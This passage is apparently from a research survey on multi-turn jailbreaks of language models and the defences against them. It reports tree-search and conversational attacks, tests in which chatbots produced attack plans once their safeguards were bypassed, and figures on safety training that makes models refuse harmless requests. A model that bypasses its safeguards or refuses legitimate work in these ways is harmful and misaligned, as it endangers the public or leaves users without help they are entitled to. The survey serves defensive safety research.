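*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to produce training data for a filter that judges whole conversations. Each node is a dialogue that includes images, PUCT chooses the branch, and GPT-4o scores all of the target's replies so far from 1 to 5. The last score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward. The researchers ran the search on 348 harmful goals with two targets and kept 756 unsafe dialogues after screening. They added 2,000 ordinary dialogues from another dataset and 1,728 altered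 copies. In some of the copies, a language model replaced the assistant's harmful replies with safe ones, which teaches the filter not to blame the assistant for a user's harmful question.

The filter is a 7-billion-parameter model that judges the user and the assistant separately. In the table, recall is the percentage of unsafe cases that a filter flags, and precision is the percentage of its flags that are correct.

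| Filter | User recall | User precision | Assistant recall | Assistant precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 17.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.6 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 98.8 |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 97.4 |

Llama Guard 4 can also process several turns and images, but it missed more than 90% of the unsafe users. A filter therefore needs suitable training as well as access to the whole conversation.

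LLaVAShield had an advantage in this test because the test dialogues came from the same collection as its training data. The unsafe dialogues came from the search and the ordinary ones from another dataset, so the filter could have learned to recognise the source as well as the harm. On VLGuard, a separate set of image-and-text inputs, it found 98.7% of the unsafe cases, but its precision fell to 83.6%. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 35% of the safe inputs, compared with about 2% for GPT-5 mini. These tests all used recorded inputs, so they don't show how LLaVAShield would perform against an attack that searches for dialogues it misses.

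Filters can also do well on synthetic conversations and poorly on human ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measures the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Llama Guard 3 and another moderation model, Qwen3Guard, both scored close to 1.0 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. A smaller detector trained only on synthetic conversations reached 0.919. The paper rejected one dataset as a main test because its harmful and harmless conversations differed in length, so a filter could score well without understanding the content.

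### MUSE-D: training on risky turns

MUSE-D, the defence half of MUSE, changes the chatbot itself and uses the search to decide which turns to train on. Yan and colleagues took requests from BeaverTails, ran MUSE-A against Llama-3-8B, and built a training set from the resulting trees:

1. They collected the successful attacks. Each example contains the dialogue, the original forbidden request and the target's harmful answer.
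2. They marked an earlier turn as risky if its value, $Q/N$, exceeded a threshold. These examples contain the dialogue up to that turn and the target's reply, which may be harmless by itself.
3. They had a model write a safer reply for every example.
4. They trained the target to prefer the safer reply to the original one.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{safe}}\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{safe}}\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

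Here $c$ is the conversation, $y$ is the original reply and $y^{\text{safe}}$ is the safer one. $\pi_\theta$ is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.4, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the safer reply and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.45.

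The paper describes weighting examples by their risk, but this formula gives every pair the same weight, so the search affects training only through the turns it selects. The threshold for selecting them is uncertain because of the inconsistent setting mentioned earlier.

Yan and colleagues trained three models on these dialogues and compared MUSE-D with ordinary DPO. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in per cent.

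| Target | Attack | Before training | Ordinary DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE-A | 44.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |

On Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO lowered MUSE-A's success rate by 32.5 points and MUSE-D lowered it by 34.5, a difference of about four requests. The best evidence for training on early turns comes from ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B, where MUSE-D stopped the attack on about 48 more requests than ordinary DPO did. A model can evidently learn to steer a conversation away from harm before anyone makes the forbidden request. But MUSE-D may also have had more training examples because it included the risky turns. Comparing it with a version trained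 on the same number of examples from randomly chosen turns would show whether the search had picked useful turns.

MUSE-A still succeeded on almost half of the requests to Qwen2.5-7B after training. Llama-3-8B generated the replies that the training discouraged, and Qwen2.5-7B may seldom have produced similar ones. Llama-3-70B, from the same family as Llama-3-8B, gained much more from the same data.

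Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely changed on the two Llama models, though Qwen2.5-7B lost two points in mathematics. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations out of 10, fell from 7.14 to 6.71, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 6.96. Yan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This is a serious omission for MUSE-D in particular, because the model that wrote the safer replies was given the forbidden request, which showed where the conversation was heading. At an early turn, the model in training has only the conversation so far, which could be identical to a harmless user's. It may therefore learn to be evasive with harmless users as well as attackers.

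MUSE-D also reduced the success rates of some single-turn attacks, even though it did not train on them. On Llama-3-8B, one attack's success rate fell from 80.0% to 42.5%, but another's fell only from 27.5% to 26.0%.

### Attacking the trained model again

Yan and colleagues do not state whether they ran MUSE-A again on the trained models or replayed conversations it had found earlier. A replay would show only that the old conversations no longer work. A new search could find other routes to the same content, as a real attacker would try to do. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on static analysis and suggest repeated rounds of attack and training as future work.

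Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, trained an attacker and a defender in alternating rounds. They introduced the method in 2025 as ACE-Safety and now call it MACE. Its PUCT search builds a tree of rewrites of a single prompt. The target receives each rewrite with no conversation history, so MACE does not train on dialogues.

The search chooses among eight categories of rewrite and can apply up to eight rewrites in a row, with a limit of 50 nodes per request. The prior gives equal weight to the attacker's confidence in its rewrite and the probability that the target's reply will not begin with a refusal. After each search, the attacker learns from the attempts that worked, and the defender learns to answer them safely. Later rounds also include attacks by the newest attacker on the previous defender and old attacks that still work on the new defender.

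After four rounds, three established single-prompt attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time on average across four models, down from 65.1% without a defence. With the best rival defence, they succeeded 11.9% of the time. These rates average GPT-4o's verdicts with the results of a search for stock refusal phrases, which is a poor way to detect jailbreaks.

Li and Song also tested the final attacker against the final defender, and the attacker succeeded 17.5% of the time on requests held back from training. An attacker that had adapted to the defence was therefore about twice as successful as the established attacks on average. MUSE-D's 1.5% could also be too low if it came from replayed conversations, because these would not have been adapted to the defence.

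Their ablations are also among the few that test the search itself. Replacing the tree search with random rewriting raised the attack success rate against the trained defender by 20.7%, while keeping the search but giving every category an equal prior raised it by 2.9%. Guided search seems to produce much better training data than random rewriting. However, the search can also combine several rewrites, so part of its advantage may come from longer sequences rather than from choosing good branches.

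### Single-turn or multi-turn training data

If the lack of conversations in safety training causes multi-turn failures, training on conversations should help more than training on single requests. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SaFeR-Steer* on a 3-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They turned single requests into dialogues of up to ten turns, including harmless ones, and had other models write safe and helpful replies. The model first learned from these examples, then trained against a "tutor" model that scored each reply and wrote the next attack in response.

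Training rewards each dialogue according to its average score and its worst turn:

$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\bar r,$$

where $r_t$ is the score of turn $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\bar r$ is the average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the worst turn. If nine turns score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with $\lambda=0.5$ the reward is only 0.45. The model therefore can't make up for one harmful answer with many good ones.

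The table shows the percentage of multi-turn dialogues that met the safety standard. Without any of this training, the figure was 12.6%.

| Training data | After learning from examples | After further training with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Multi-turn | 41.6 | 55.5 |

Including multi-turn conversations in the training data made a large difference. A dialogue passes only if its turns average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, so a failed dialogue is not necessarily a jailbreak. The training and test dialogues also came from similar pipelines, which favours the multi-turn version. But the full method also raised the safety score from 42.3 to 67.0 and the helpfulness score from 18.5 to 43.9 on an independent set of dialogues.

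When the tutor did not adapt its attacks, the share of safe dialogues was 51.1%, only 4.5 points lower than when it did. Leaving out the initial examples reduced the share to 24.5%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *TRACE*. They trained only on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one, and tested the result on seven multi-turn attacks. TRACE gives more weight to the words in the safe reply that lead to a refusal, which it finds by comparing the original model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. In the rejected reply, it targets selected words and their likely alternatives, so that the model can't just switch to a synonym.

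Li and colleagues report that the average attack success rate across five models fell from 52.8% to 29.0%. TRACE had the lowest rate of the methods tested in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Some protection can therefore carry over from single requests to conversations, although 29.0% is still high.

They also derive conditions for this to happen. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected number of unsafe turns in a conversation with the trained model, then under their assumptions

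$$\mathcal{R}\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L.$$

$B$ adds up the original model's probability of producing unsafe words at each point in these conversations. A share $\rho$ of that risk comes from points that match a training example with the same harmful purpose, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed the unsafe words in that example. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between the example and the conversation, and $L$ is any new risk that training creates elsewhere. With $\rho=0.8$, $\Delta=3$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $L=0$, the bound is about 31% of $B$. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 1.5 because the conversation differs more from the example, the bound no longer shows any reduction.

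The formula makes the training-gap explanation more precise. Single-turn training helps in a conversation only to the extent that the model treats the conversation as similar to the single-turn training examples. The formula doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safer than the original, because $B$ uses the trained model's conversations, and the original might have had different ones.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

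A model that refuses every request also stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on MUSE-D and several other methods. They trained every method on the same dialogues, half of them attacks and half harmless, and had GPT-5 mini judge the replies. XSTest and XSB are sets of requests used to measure over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

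| Model | Training | Safe replies, five multi-turn tests | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MUSE-D | 67.2 | 8.4 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | MUSE-D | 85.7 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MTSA | 84.8 | 38.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ShallowDefend, rule | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
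| Qwen3-8B | ShallowDefend, judge | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

MUSE-D had few drawbacks on Llama-3.1-8B but barely improved its safety. It made Qwen3-8B much safer but nearly tripled its refusals on both over-refusal tests. In the original study, by contrast, MUSE-D worked better on Llama models. Ma and colleagues produced the dialogues with other attacks and applied MUSE-D's published risk rules to them, so their comparison tests the training method and not the MUSE-A search.

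ShallowDefend makes the chatbot assess the user's intent and write a decision to comply or refuse before replying. In the "rule" version, training rewards the decision if it matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn the full reward by writing "refuse" and not replying. In the "judge" version, a classifier scores the reply instead, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

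Every method that raised the average safe rate above 80% also led to refusals of at least 16.8% of XSTest requests and 39.4% of XSB requests. MTSA and MUSE-D made Qwen3-8B about equally safe, but MTSA led to almost twice as many refusals on XSTest. Telling the untrained Qwen3-8B to assess intent and decide before replying raised both its safe rate, from 46.1% to 71.8%, and its refusal rate on XSB, from 15.6% to 37.9%.

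The protection was also incomplete. On jailbreak conversations written by human testers, no version gave safe replies more than 75.2% of the time, though the best versions exceeded 97% on the kinds of attacks used in training.

Li and Song report a smaller increase in over-refusal for MACE, between 1.5 and 2.0 points on the three models tested. On Mistral 7B, for example, it rose from 15.0% to 16.9%. The defender's reward may partly explain why the increase was smaller, because it counts how responsible and constructive a reply is as well as how harmless. Other alternating methods also try to stop the defender from refusing everything. *MAGIC* (2026) trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), whose attacker holds multi-turn conversations, rewards the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. Ma and colleagues also used an equal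 mix, but their models still refused more, so the mix alone is not enough to prevent the increase.

Measured harmlessness also depends on how researchers score refusals. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) rates a bare refusal below one that gives reasons. By that standard, existing safety training often lowered models' harmlessness scores.

Models can become less helpful in long conversations even without extra safety training. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each. As the conversations went on, the share of prompts that DeepSeek-R1 answered in full fell from 70% to 56%. The paper attributes the decline to models losing track of the context.

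Conversation can also correct an unnecessary refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) gave 14 models requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. The models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the user needed in the first turn, and 37.0% to 75.2% after the user explained the purpose in later turns. A harmless user who adds context after a refusal can look much like an attacker who does the same. Training that makes a model more suspicious as context accumulates could therefore remove this benefit, and single-turn over-refusal tests would not detect the loss.

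## Tests of frontier models and public chatbots

Researchers tested MUSE-A, DAMON and BLUEPRINT on models from 2025 or earlier, and did not use public chat products. Other tests cover newer models and, in a few cases, the products themselves. None of these other tests is reported to have used UCT, so they don't measure how well it works on current systems. They do show how well models keep refusing when attacked with other kinds of search or by persistent people.

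### Tree search on three Claude models

The largest of these tests covers three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests, using attacker models without refusal training. When the scorer that guided an attack flagged a reply as harmful, five judge models from different companies reviewed it, and it counted as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The table gives confirmed jailbreaks as a percentage of attempts.

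| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not run |
| One rewritten message, no feedback | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |

The figures for repeated rewriting come from incomplete runs that covered different parts of the request set, so they are only a rough guide.

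The tree search is Mehrotra and colleagues' Tree of Attacks. Franco set it to keep up to four prompts, write three variants of each, and stop after three levels. Starting from a single prompt, that allows at most 24 messages to the target per request. The nodes are alternative versions of one prompt, not turns of a dialogue, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of conversation history. They show that a single prompt can still get through when a program keeps rewriting it, although these models almost always resist fixed templates.

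On the two Fable models, about half of the tree search's successes came at the first of the three levels, before the program had any replies to learn from. Much of the search's success may therefore come from making several tries at a well-written message, as seems to be true for MUSE-A. On Fable 5.1, one rewritten message did almost as well as the whole search. The study doesn't report a success rate for the plain requests, so some of the successes may be on requests that the models would have answered anyway.

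Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can't count as a jailbreak. Across the tree search and the single-message attack, it produced text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew a reply, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from answering less often. But the three models answered different sets of prompts, so these adjusted rates aren't directly comparable. An empty reply also protects against misuse just as effectively as a written refusal, though it may frustrate harmless users.

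Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer attacker model that also scored the replies to guide the tree search, so the higher rate on Fable 5.1 is not clear evidence that it is weaker. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the replies flagged in the Fable 5.1 search, compared with 54.4% for Opus 4.8 and 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer was apparently stricter, so it may have missed more real jailbreaks, which would make Fable 5.1 look better than it is. A stronger attacker would have the opposite effect. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

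The order of the models also depends on how many judges have to agree. With the tree search and the single-message attack combined, Fable 5.1 had the highest rate under the four-judge rule, at 8.19% against 5.76% for Opus 4.8. If one judge is enough, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 10.39% against 9.91%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. One judge marked only 20% of the flagged replies as harmful, while the other four marked between 58% and 67%, so the result of requiring all five to agree depends mostly on that one judge.

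### Successes per attempt and per request

Franco's rates count attempts, while most of the benchmark rates discussed earlier count requests. Suppose a tester makes $m$ independent attempts at each of $N$ requests, and an attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The two expected rates are

$$\text{per attempt}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i,\qquad \text{per request}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^m\right].$$

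If every attempt has a 5% chance of success and the tester makes six per request, the success rate is 5% per attempt and 26.5% per request. If instead one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, both rates are 5%. The rate per attempt is the same in both cases, although with enough attempts the first target would answer every request and the second would answer only one in 20.

In Franco's study, each tree search attempt is a complete search for one request, so its success rate per attempt is also its rate per request. The fixed templates had six attempts per request. On Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, which could represent anywhere from 14 to 80 different requests, or 0.18% to 1.02% of all requests. The tree search's success rate was therefore 50 times that of the templates per attempt, but perhaps only eight times per request. Its lead per message could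 be smaller still. If every search had used all 24 messages, its success rate would be about 0.4% per message, roughly twice that of the templates.

### Tempest on ten recent models

Tempest, unlike Franco's search, builds a tree of dialogues. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran it in December 2025 on ten models from eight developers, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and up to five turns per branch. The ten included no Claude or Gemini models, and the two from OpenAI were open-weight models, not those behind ChatGPT.

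Young reports all calls to the target, including those in branches that the search dropped. Dividing this total by the number of successes gives a more complete count of calls per success than the figures for the UCT attacks, which leave out failed searches.

| Target | Success rate | Calls to the target per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
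| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 13.1 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 103.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 109.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 77.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 66.8 |

The attack on Mistral Large 3 had a 100% success rate and needed only 115 calls for 100 successes. Tree search was therefore hardly necessary, and the result doesn't show how the model would respond in later turns. The attack also succeeded on most requests to the two GPT-OSS models, but it needed about 90 times as many calls per success.

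The paper lists an average of 22.7 turns to jailbreak MiniMax M2, although conversations were limited to five turns. The figure appears to be the average total number of turns stored per request, including failed requests, so it doesn't measure the length of a successful conversation.

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies, and was also one of the targets. In a random sample of 500 conversations, Llama Guard 3 agreed with its verdicts 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 marked 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard 3 cleared, and the reverse happened 32 times. By Llama Guard 3's count, the success rate in that sample would be about eight percentage points lower. The finding that most of these models are easy to attack still holds, but differences of a few points between targets are too small to be meaningful.

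Attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, had a success rate 55 percentage points lower than attacks on the ordinary Kimi K2. Young attributes the gap to the reasoning. Moonshot AI released the two as separate models, so their training may also differ. The paper also cites studies in which reasoning made models less safe, especially against attacks designed to exploit the reasoning.

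### Single-turn and multi-turn rates on closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, published on May 27, 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapted its messages to the model's replies. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for seven of the 15 models.

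| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

A low single-turn rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal single-turn rates, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. In a blog post about the report, Cisco describes multi-turn vulnerability as a structural property of current frontier models. The rates support this in that no model stopped every attack, but not every model was weaker in conversation.

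Conley and Chang measured the two rates on different sets of prompts, so the tests are not paired. They chose difficult prompts on purpose, and part of each gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Comparisons between models are fairer because they ran the same tests on every model.

The multi-turn rates are also per attack, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks. The reported rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 11%. If its attacks succeeded independently, about 43% of its conversations would include at least one success. If the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, that share would be close to 11%. The report's confidence intervals treat attacks as independent trials, but attacks in the same conversation are probably related, so the intervals are likely too narrow.

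With reasoning turned on, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 45 points lower, while its single-turn rate was only 10 points lower. Together with Young's result for Kimi K2, this suggests that reasoning helps models detect where a conversation is leading, though neither study examined the reasoning to check.

### Covert tests of public chatbots

Conley and Chang state that they measured models, not finished products with their own instructions and filters. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested finished products. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the tests to May. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 16, 2026 and released it to the public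 on November 18.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes GAO's test of the four most used platforms as of April. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals, deleted content or suspended accounts. The investigators got around these with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

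Cisco's researchers had reported a similar outcome in July. Constantin (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, writes in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that they obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest multi-turn rate in Cisco's May report. That rate was for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and covered many kinds of harm, so it does not measure how often biological questions succeeded on the three chatbots.

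Neither GAO nor Cisco describes using UCT in these product tests. People can evidently get past a finished product's safeguards without it, but the tests don't show whether they needed a conversation to do so. GAO keeps its methods secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't separate the effect of earlier turns from that of better wording or repeated tries.

The GAO test also cannot provide a success rate, because it used one scenario per platform and counted plans obtained, not messages refused. GAO does not disclose which platform produced which plan, and comparing the platforms would be unreliable anyway because they had different tasks. A laboratory benchmark measures rates over many requests and can compare methods, but it usually leaves out the safeguards around the product. GAO tested those safeguards as they stood that spring and found that they did not stop a determined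 user who had half a day.

According to Raw Story, the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. GAO says the information wasn't new. It claims that the chatbots turned the information into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months, and a control group would have tested that claim. The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since May, and the maker of Grok pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, which has different moderation rules.

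Some public chatbots fail even when no search is used to attack them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ten public chatbots prompts with clues about the user's violent motives. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in March 2026 that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. A test of a search method on a public chatbot should therefore also include plain requests as a baseline.

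### How safeguards raise the cost of a search

Computing costs do little to deter an attacker. Young estimates that the Tempest runs cost about $2,400 in total, or less than $3 per success. Public products add other obstacles, which most hinder searches that involve many refused attempts.

Message limits can slow a search. In October 2025, ChatGPT allowed 10 messages to its main model every five hours on a free account and 160 every three hours on a paid one, according to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted an NBC News investigation. A failed BLUEPRINT search takes 96 messages, so it would last at least 45 hours on a free account but could fit into a single three-hour period on a paid one. A limit can also make an attack easier by moving the attacker to a weaker model. ChatGPT switched users who ran out of messages to a smaller model, where NBC's attack worked 49% of the time, though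 it failed on the main model.

A classifier that checks replies makes successful attacks rarer. Suppose a model complies in 5% of conversations and the classifier blocks 90% of the harmful replies, regardless of how the attacker obtained them. An attacker then needs an average of 200 conversations instead of 20. At four messages each, that is 800 messages instead of 80, and the minimum time on the free account rises from 35 hours to more than 16 days. If the product replaces every blocked reply with the same notice, the judge also can't distinguish a near miss from a firm refusal, so UCT has no partial scores to guide it. However, as the experiments with filters showed, a classifier may miss harm that is spread over several messages, and the attacker's search favours conversations that the classifier misses.

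Each refusal adds to the risk of an account ban. If each refused message has a 2% chance of leading to a suspension, a user who succeeds after three refusals has a 94% chance of still having the account, compared with 15% for a search that meets 95 refusals. The attacker can open another account, but a tree search then has to replay the opening turns of the conversations from the first one.

OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but some of them had already received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. One of the chatbots in the GAO test likewise locked the investigators' account only after it had supplied the plan. A ban this late doesn't prevent the first successful attack, but it makes the next search harder.

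An operator reviewing logs has more time to notice a pattern, and a tree search repeats itself in ways that few ordinary users would. The probes in a failed five-turn MUSE-A rollout leave five copies of the original forbidden request in the logs. BLUEPRINT can open 24 chats with the same goal. An operator that compares conversations across an account could spot either pattern even if no single message looks dangerous, but an attacker who spreads the search over several accounts would be harder to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that violated its policies since February 2024. That count also covers scams, hacking and influence campaigns, and it can't include networks that OpenAI missed.
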